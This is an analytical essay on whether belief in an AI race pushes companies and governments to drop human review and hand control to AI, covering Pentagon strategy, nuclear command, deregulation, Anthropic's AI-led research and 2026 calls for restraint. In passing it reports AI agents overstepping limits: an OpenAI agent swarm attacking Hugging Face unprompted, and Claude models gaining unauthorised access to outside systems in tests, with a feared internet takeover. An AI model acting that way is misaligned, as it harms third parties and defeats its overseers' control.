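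The companies also behave as if they were racing. In early 2026, according to Futures Garden's critical essay *The AI Race*, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan didn't say which competitors he meant, but Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google.

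Belief helped to create this race as well. OpenAI's founders acted on their expectations about Google, and in doing so turned a field with one leader into a contest. The prophecy was only partly self-fulfilling, because DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010.

A Hoover Institution (2026) paper treats two races as real, one among about five companies and another between the United States and China, and describes both as barely under control. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition with China is real but questions whether it is a decisive race to AGI.

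The two contests also intensify each other. When an American company releases a better model, Chinese laboratories learn what is possible and work to match it. American officials then see China catching up, and companies can cite this when they oppose safety laws at home. Congress could slow all the American companies at once, so that none would fear being overtaken by another, but the companies would reply that China would then overtake them. That reply is more plausible today, with Chinese models only months behind, than it was in 2017, when Altman warned of a Chinese AGI project.

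## Whether belief in an unavoidable race leads people to hand control to AI

A company or an army that fears being overtaken can spend more, hire more people or check its work less. Checking less is often the cheapest option, and it becomes more tempting as AI does more of the work. If an AI system writes a program in an hour and an engineer takes two days to review it, the review causes nearly all the delay.

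A review is worth keeping if it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose one costs 1 in staff time and has a 2 per cent chance of catching a mistake that would cost 100. It prevents an average loss of 2, so a manager keeps it. Now suppose the delay also adds a 0.1 per cent chance of losing to a rival. If losing would cost 500, the delay adds an expected loss of 0.5, and the review is still worthwhile. If the manager believes that the loser of this race loses everything, and puts that loss at 5,000, the expected loss from the delay is 5, and the manager drops the review.

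The belief that nobody can leave the race may also make people feel less responsible. If a manager drops a review because competitors have dropped theirs and something goes wrong, the manager can say there was no choice. Dropping it because it was tedious would offer no such excuse. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the AI industry, similarly argues that talk of AGI as inevitable, "as though the race to create AGI has its own momentum", gives governments an excuse to ignore what AI is already doing to people.

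Rivals then give each other reasons to delegate decisions to AI. If one army lets AI choose targets in seconds, officers in the other army start to look slow. Each side also has to guess how far the other has gone, because satellites can't show whether anyone reads the AI's recommendations before approving them. One side's boast about speed could therefore lead the other to give up checks that the first side still has.

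An organisation would also drop the review without a race if AI became reliable enough. In the example, if the chance of catching the costly mistake fell from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the review would save 0.5 on average and still cost 1. So when an organisation stops checking, we can't tell whether the race was the reason without some idea of what it would have done with the same AI and no rival.

### The Pentagon's strategy

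Pete Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment comes from a six-page memorandum he signed on 9 January 2026. It is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He adds that the department "must accept" that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He doesn't estimate either risk or name any kind of decision for which the balance might be different.

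He doesn't define alignment either. He probably means the alignment of AI systems, though in an office memorandum the word could also mean getting departments to agree. The Decoder also takes it to mean AI alignment in *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, which reports that the Navy has adopted the same trade-off.

Hegseth's orders show his priorities more clearly than the comparison does. Officials must measure how quickly seven leading projects put AI to use and report the results every month, but he doesn't ask for a comparable report on the AI's mistakes. New models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and he sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into a statute. Officials are to judge risks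 "as if we were at war".

Hegseth has treated review as delay and given a race as the reason, but he has not ordered anyone to take people out of decisions to use force. One of the seven projects will develop AI agents to help manage battles, including the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), but Hegseth calls this decision support. An older department rule, which he doesn't mention, requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The new board might be able to waive that rule, because it is a directive rather than a statute.

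It is less clear that belief in a race caused the memorandum. Hegseth never names China, and he writes that the pace of American commercial AI fuels the race. He also thinks the United States is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is comfortably ahead becomes more careful, but Hegseth wants to go faster. The memorandum also attacks diversity policies and "utopian idealism", and tells officials to buy AI without usage restrictions that go beyond the law. Someone with these views might want fewer constraints on the armed forces even if no other country had AI.

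The department's generative AI platform had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to The Decoder. That is about half of the three million people Hegseth wanted to reach. Staff use it for everything from office tasks to combat operations, though many probably use it only for paperwork. These figures don't show how carefully staff check its output.

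### Nuclear command

Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019), goes much further. It suggests that the president could decide in advance how to answer each kind of nuclear attack, and that an AI system would then detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and order it. Lowther and McGiffin, who both worked in military education, were worried about how little time a president would have to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six.

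Much of their reasoning follows the pattern described above. They treat time to think as a weakness, see the rival's weapons as leaving no choice, and cite the rival's automation as a precedent. That precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed the Dead Hand, which Russia is believed to have kept. But Perimeter still kept a person involved. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, if the system detected an attack and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official.

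The pressure in this case came from faster missiles, and would have existed even if nobody had mentioned an AI race. It also left room for responses other than AI. Lowther and McGiffin listed three: building forces that could survive a first strike, improving early warning and being ready to strike first, or putting Russia and China under the same time pressure so that they would negotiate. With the first option, a country confident that its submarines could retaliate the next day wouldn't have to decide anything in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin said they were concerned mainly about the shrinking time, not about which option the government chose.

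O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, opposed the idea soon afterwards. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan have since declared support for human control over nuclear weapons, in statements listed in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. President Biden and President Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024, two years after the American chip controls. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw their agreement as part of a growing international consensus.

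In May 2026, four months after Hegseth's memorandum, the Trump administration repeated the American pledge and said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Leaders who believe in a race can evidently still refuse to hand a decision to a machine if they fear its mistakes enough.

These promises require little sacrifice, however, since few presidents would want to give away the power to launch. The Arms Control Association notes that governments haven't agreed on definitions and aren't discussing how to enforce the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by human control. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition.

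A president could also make the final decision while relying on AI for the warning, the damage estimate and the list of options, with only minutes to question any of them. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a commitment to human control, and think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They are predicting how states will behave under pressure, and for now those states' public commitments favor human control.

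### Laws and the China argument

When politicians drop a safety rule, they give companies more freedom but affect delegation to AI only indirectly, since no AI system gains the power to make decisions. The rule might have required a company to test a model or keep the ability to shut it down, and without it the public has less power to check what companies hand over to AI.

California's SB 1047 would have required both of these things for the most powerful models. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it covered the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. His veto message began by noting how many of the world's leading AI companies were in California,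 so he may have been thinking more about the state's economy than about China.

The 2025 AI Action Plan tied deregulation directly to the race. It called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging states from regulating AI, and getting the government, especially the defence department, to adopt AI faster. But it also called for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, partly because the armed forces need systems they can rely on. Belief in a race can therefore give people a reason to seek more control over AI when that control makes AI more useful.

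In May 2026 Trump stopped an order on AI and cybersecurity, citing competition with China. Some of the heads of leading AI companies he had invited to the signing were already flying to Washington when the White House called it off. Trump said that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, who had left his White House post, called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead.

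The draft was mild. It made early government access to companies' models voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein also quote a source who said Trump simply "hates regulation". Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI models, lobbied against the order too. Trump might therefore have stopped the order even if China had no AI industry.

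Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences. The signed order gives the commerce secretary a part in the consultations and cuts the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory.

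If the argument about China had any effect on the final text, it may have cut the government's optional access by 60 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also shows the same administration moving towards more checking. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special treatment. Officials wanted this because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had proved alarmingly good at finding weaknesses in software.

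Gilad Abiri, the law professor who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the thinking behind such decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He assumes for the sake of argument that national security is what matters, and says the sacrifice would improve it only if it produced a lasting lead, oversight slowed companies down a great deal, and hurrying made the country safer. He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. And without safeguards, dangerous abilities become easier for everyone to get, including the rival.

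An advocate of racing could cite the short lead as a reason not to slow down. If a competitor is two months behind, a leader that spends three months on a test could lose its place, which is close to what Sacks feared. Abiri's evidence that regulation helps innovation also comes largely from research on environmental rules. Car makers had years to adapt to those rules, and nobody thought a few months' delay would decide who dominated the world.

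Abiri writes that the idea survives because people have convinced themselves of it and because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If it survives mainly because it is useful to those companies and politicians, proving it false won't change much.

The China argument has also lost some important votes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban said the country would otherwise lose the race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December. The same month, Trump issued an order meant to override state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects that order with the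 cybersecurity order of the following June.

The California and New York laws are weaker than SB 1047: they mostly require companies to disclose things, and do little to make them wait before releasing a model. If race talk makes people less willing to accept delay, the first checks to go would be the ones that cause it, and the cut from 90 days to 30 fits this too. But companies usually prefer disclosure to compulsory testing because it costs them less, even in industries without a foreign rival.

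### AI research inside Anthropic

AI companies are also giving AI more of the work of building its successors. This kind of delegation could matter more than most, because whoever directs the research helps decide what later systems will be like. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company estimated Claude's share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

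Rivalry doesn't explain the timing well. Anthropic had been competing with OpenAI and Google for years, and there is no sign that its staff suddenly became more convinced of a race between February and August. But its models had become much more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to be informative. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what it could measure. Anthropic says that delegating to AI speeds up its work, and a laboratory with no competitors would want that too.

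Rivalry may affect how closely people supervise AI more than how much research they let it lead. A monopolist and a company with two close competitors might both let AI lead a quarter of their research, but the monopolist could take the time to have someone check every result. Anthropic's percentage would not distinguish these cases. That would require knowing how many hours people spend reviewing each AI-led project, and whether those hours fall after a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is better evidence of rivalry's influence, because Jared Kaplan gave competitors as the reason.

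Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down five days before Campbell's article appeared, while Anthropic was giving AI a growing share of its research. People who think competition forces companies to hand work to AI would expect this. But Anthropic might also have found Claude too useful to give up, whatever its competitors did.

### Would organisations delegate anyway?

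The Anthropic figures suggest an objection to the whole argument, which is that organisations delegate when they benefit from it, whether or not there is a race. In the mid-2010s, Australia's government began to calculate welfare debts automatically and stopped having staff check most of them. Ministers wanted to save money, not to compete with a foreign rival. The program was far simpler than modern AI. Its method was unlawful, and the government had to refund or cancel well over a billion Australian dollars of debts. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect companies to replace people for ordinary commercial reasons.

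This objection accounts well for the use of chatbots in offices and AI in laboratories. It explains less about Hegseth's memorandum, in which he argued that the country should accept more risk from imperfect AI because waiting was worse. He didn't claim that AI had become reliable enough to need less testing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators ask for evidence, companies worry about lawsuits, and systems that do well in tests often fail in practice. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

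They also doubt that careless companies win, and the history of self-driving cars gives this view some support. Uber sold its self-driving business two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after an accident in 2023 and later closed its robotaxi service. Waymo, a more cautious competitor, kept expanding. People at the time described the race between these companies in much the same language as the one over AI, and regulators and the public punished those that hurried.

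In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, still argued that the pace of AI's effects would depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. But they took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, where the constraints they describe are weak. Internal experiments have no patients or passengers who could sue if something goes wrong, and they don't need a regulator's approval.

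Each objection can be right about a different kind of work. People will let AI draft their emails whether or not they have heard of a race, and presidents have so far kept the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Race talk probably matters most for work between these extremes, where a mistake would be serious but only an internal rule or a habit keeps someone checking. An institution's safeguards slow delegation only as long as the people in charge want to keep them, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has power over this kind of rule.

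### How to test willingness to give up control

The experiments with renamed games measured whether people cooperated with each other. To test the argument about delegation, researchers would have to measure how much control people hand to a machine when they believe they are in a race.

Researchers could ask 800 military officers to run a simulated air-defence post. An AI system would recommend whether to fire at each approaching aircraft, and the officers could either accept its advice or spend time checking it. They would be split into four equal groups. The first would hear nothing about a rival, and the second would hear that another team was doing the same task. The third and fourth would also hear that the teams were in a race that neither could leave, and that the slower side would lose everything. The fourth would also learn that the other team checked every recommendation. Everyone's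 pay would depend in the same way on their own speed and accuracy, so the groups would differ only in what the researchers had told them. In each group, the AI would be right 90 per cent of the time for half the officers and 99 per cent of the time for the other half.

If usefulness explains delegation, officers should check the better AI less, and the story about a race should make no difference. If belief in a race matters, officers who hear the story should check less than those who know only that another team exists, even with the same AI. If they are mainly afraid of what the other side has delegated, learning that the other side still checks everything should make them more careful again. The researchers could also let officers switch to automatic firing for the rest of the session, then ask who would be to blame for a mistake. Their answers would help show whether people who think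 they have no choice also feel less responsible.

Officers might take more risks in a simulation than in a real headquarters because nobody dies, or fewer because no enemy is attacking them. Pentagon records would help to settle this. Researchers could compare the requirements that the Barrier Removal Board waives with the accidents that follow, and ask the officials who requested the waivers what they would have done without a rival. Many of those records are likely to stay classified for years.

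## Whether public calls for restraint can weaken a race

If companies and governments hurry partly because of what they expect their rivals to do, changing those expectations should be able to slow them down. In 2026 people tried this in public, and many of them worked for the leading companies.

On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

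The signatories accepted part of the race narrative, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But they thought governments could reduce this pressure, and they didn't mention China. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. Researchers who privately want to slow down may keep hurrying because they assume their competitors don't want to. That is harder to assume once the competitors' chief scientists have signed the same letter. In a stag hunt, this could be enough to make holding back the better choice.

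Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

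He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, all heads of rival companies, backed the call for restraint within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, says there that the companies seem to see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if assurance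 is all they lack, they are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, and talking may help. We can't tell from their statements which game they are in, because a chief executive who only wanted the others to slow down would say the same things.

### The replies

President Trump's answer on 13 September was that whoever wins AI wins. He was also replying to people he called "very negative forces", who he said were raising scenarios that would not happen. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports this, citing Reuters. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the same day that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Two days later, Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing that edge, though Amodei hadn't asked for one. Treasury Secretary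 Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they built, but also wanted to stay ahead of China.

They objected to anything that would make the United States lose its lead, but none of them rejected safeguards altogether. Trump and Johnson both spoke of guardrails, and by the end of September Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

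On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. If public calls for restraint work by assuring competitors that everyone will hold back, they produce the kind of coordination that antitrust law is meant to prevent when companies set prices. The subscribers assume that the statements had this effect, which the filing of a suit doesn't prove.

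In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into proposals for legislation in November. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself.

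People who favor much stricter rules than Sacks also share some of that suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the competition and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Neither objection concerns China, so even if Americans stopped fearing China, they would still have to decide whether to trust a company that proposes limits on its own industry.

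### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei attached a condition to the September appeal. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because otherwise those projects could overtake them. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

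He can argue that this is consistent. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that people who warned China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down were "absolutely correct". He also said that both countries had good reasons to keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger". In 2026 he thought he had such evidence, so he could change his mind about the danger and keep his view of China. Earlier that year Anthropic had called for democracies to establish a "commanding lead", partly to avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck contest. Armstrong and colleagues' model follows the same reasoning, since its leader takes more care when the runner-up is far behind.

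His condition limits how long American companies can slow down. If they are six months ahead, they can take four extra months for safety work and still be two months ahead. After that they have to move about as fast as the Chinese laboratories or lose the lead, so a lasting slowdown requires China to slow down too. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the American lead and allow more time for safety work, but they could also make China less willing to agree to a slowdown.

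Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, argues that slowing down would not use up the American lead, because Chinese companies would probably slow down as well. Hyams writes that they own an estimated 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and make much of their progress by distilling American models. If half of their progress depended on new American models, a four-month American delay would shorten the lead by only about two months. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The 2026 Stanford AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of some rankings, which is hard to reconcile with Hyams's claim about distillation because a company can't overtake another just by copying it.

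Critics say that Amodei renews the race narrative he wants to restrain. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what kind of lead matters or how it would produce military domination. An army needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to turn a better AI model into drones. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act first.

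Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey China. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says first that the Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and then that they could dominate democracies if they kept control. His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is the weaker part of the passage, because he wrote the essay partly in response to an American company's failure to prevent one.

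In November Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He keeps most of the race narrative and rejects only the conclusion that everyone must go as fast as possible. This may be the right view, but people can easily quote one half of it without the other.

The condition also did little to protect Amodei from accusations of helping China. Days after the first essay, Leavy published a comment titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). Trump and Johnson replied by warning about the danger of losing to China, which Amodei had already conceded. They had their own reasons to say this, and might have said it more forcefully if he had left China out.

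### What Chinese commentators heard

Public calls for restraint can weaken a race between countries only if the other country believes them. The reaction in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, was scornful. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that both the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials refusing one wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the appeals a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming edge.

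Ma's reading goes too far, since Amodei proposed limits on American companies as well. But it has some basis, because Amodei wanted to slow down only as far as America's lead allowed, while making it harder for China to buy chips. A Chinese official who believed everything in the essay would still have expected the Americans to try to stay ahead.

State newspapers choose experts who suit their line, so these articles show how the party wanted readers to understand the appeals, but they are poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately believed. On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded officially to the slowdown debate. He criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for AI to develop in an open and inclusive way. Eleven days later, despite the scorn in its newspapers, his government agreed to talk to Washington about AI's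 risks.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result on AI came from the Washington meeting, and both governments published it. They established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident.

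The two governments used different names for the dialogue in public. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference matters little in itself, but it is a reason for caution about anything that only one side has announced.

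American officials soon made clear that they had conceded little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Within about a week of the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting. It is unclear whether this hour-long conversation was the exchange the two governments had promised for November.

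The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, a much narrower promise. Under the second wording, an army could let AI pick a thousand targets in an operation that a general had launched.

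Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also thought China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own.

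Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe how such measures can keep a race going. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. Liu and Widder studied the reaction to DeepSeek's R1, which the company had trained on Nvidia chips made less powerful to comply with American export controls. American officials took its success as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media said it showed that the controls had failed and that sanctions push Chinese firms to innovate, so both sides had a reason to carry on. But Liu and Widder compared what people said, which doesn't show how much of the policy the talk caused. A more immediate cause of the November restrictions may have been the resignation, just before them, of Nvidia's chief executive over an alleged affair with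 a suspected Chinese agent.

### The 2023 letter and the space race

An earlier appeal achieved much less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded his own AI company that year.

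Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In the September essay he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, and compares studying the safety of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the letter had proposed using the time to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Three years later Amodei was also asking for safety standards and outside evaluators, which might have been easier to arrange before the companies were worth a trillion dollars.

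The space race shows what rivals can agree on while competing. In September 1963 President Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the moon together. Congress responded by forbidding NASA to spend money on a joint landing with a communist country without congressional approval. Yet in January 1967, two and a half years before Apollo 11 landed, the two governments signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids any state to claim the moon as its territory.

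The most important treaty came before the race was over, and it didn't slow either side down. It ruled out some dangerous things that neither government badly wanted to do. The incident channel and the promise of human involvement in military decisions look similar to that treaty, because they could prevent a disaster without delaying any model. Amodei's pacing plan is more like Kennedy's joint mission, because it would change how the two countries compete, which is much harder to agree on.

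### What each view predicted

If race talk keeps a race going, appeals from inside the leading companies should have weakened it, and officials who believed in the race should have cited China as a reason to resist those appeals. Both happened to some extent. Within a day, the companies' heads agreed with one another, at least in public, and Trump and Johnson cited China in response. Two governments that had each described AI as a contest then opened a dialogue about AI's dangers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals in such a race can't cooperate at all.

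Believers in competitive compulsion would have expected companies to refuse to slow down alone, and governments to agree only to measures that would not weaken their position. These predictions were rather more accurate. In September, the only step Anthropic took by itself was to admit outside evaluators, which does not require a company to slow down. To limit the pace of progress, it wanted its competitors and governments to act too. The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk, but the US still tightened its chip controls.

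Each side can also explain the evidence that seems to favor the other. Constructivists can say that the appeals achieved little because Amodei repeated the claim about China that officials used as their excuse. Determinists can say that the governments started talking because AI had become visibly more dangerous, so cooperation was now in their interest. In the RAND model, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face makes mutual restraint more attractive even without public appeals.

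Amodei's essay may have persuaded people, or they may have been reacting to the same events that persuaded him. The incidents, warnings and summits came within a few months of one another. On 1 September OpenAI said one of its models had reached the company's threshold for critical cyber capabilities. Eight days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The essay appeared that same week.

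Some of the diplomacy had also started before the appeals could have influenced it. Xi called for shared rules on AI in Shanghai on 17 July, eleven days before the employees published their letter. Bessent worked on the incident channel in talks before the Washington summit, and the state visit must have been arranged before Amodei's essay came out, twelve days before Xi arrived.

Money and elections offer further explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had reasons both to look responsible and to keep growing. AI shares fell after the September appeals, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. In November the Republicans lost the midterm elections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought a deal on farm exports could help Trump in the agricultural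 states where the party had suffered. That would give Trump a reason to be friendly to Xi regardless of what anyone says about AI.

People made similar appeals in 2023 and 2026 but got different responses. This comparison can't show whether events or the speakers made officials and executives listen in 2026, because both had changed. In 2023, AI agents hadn't attacked anyone, and most of the people who signed that year's letter didn't run a leading AI company.
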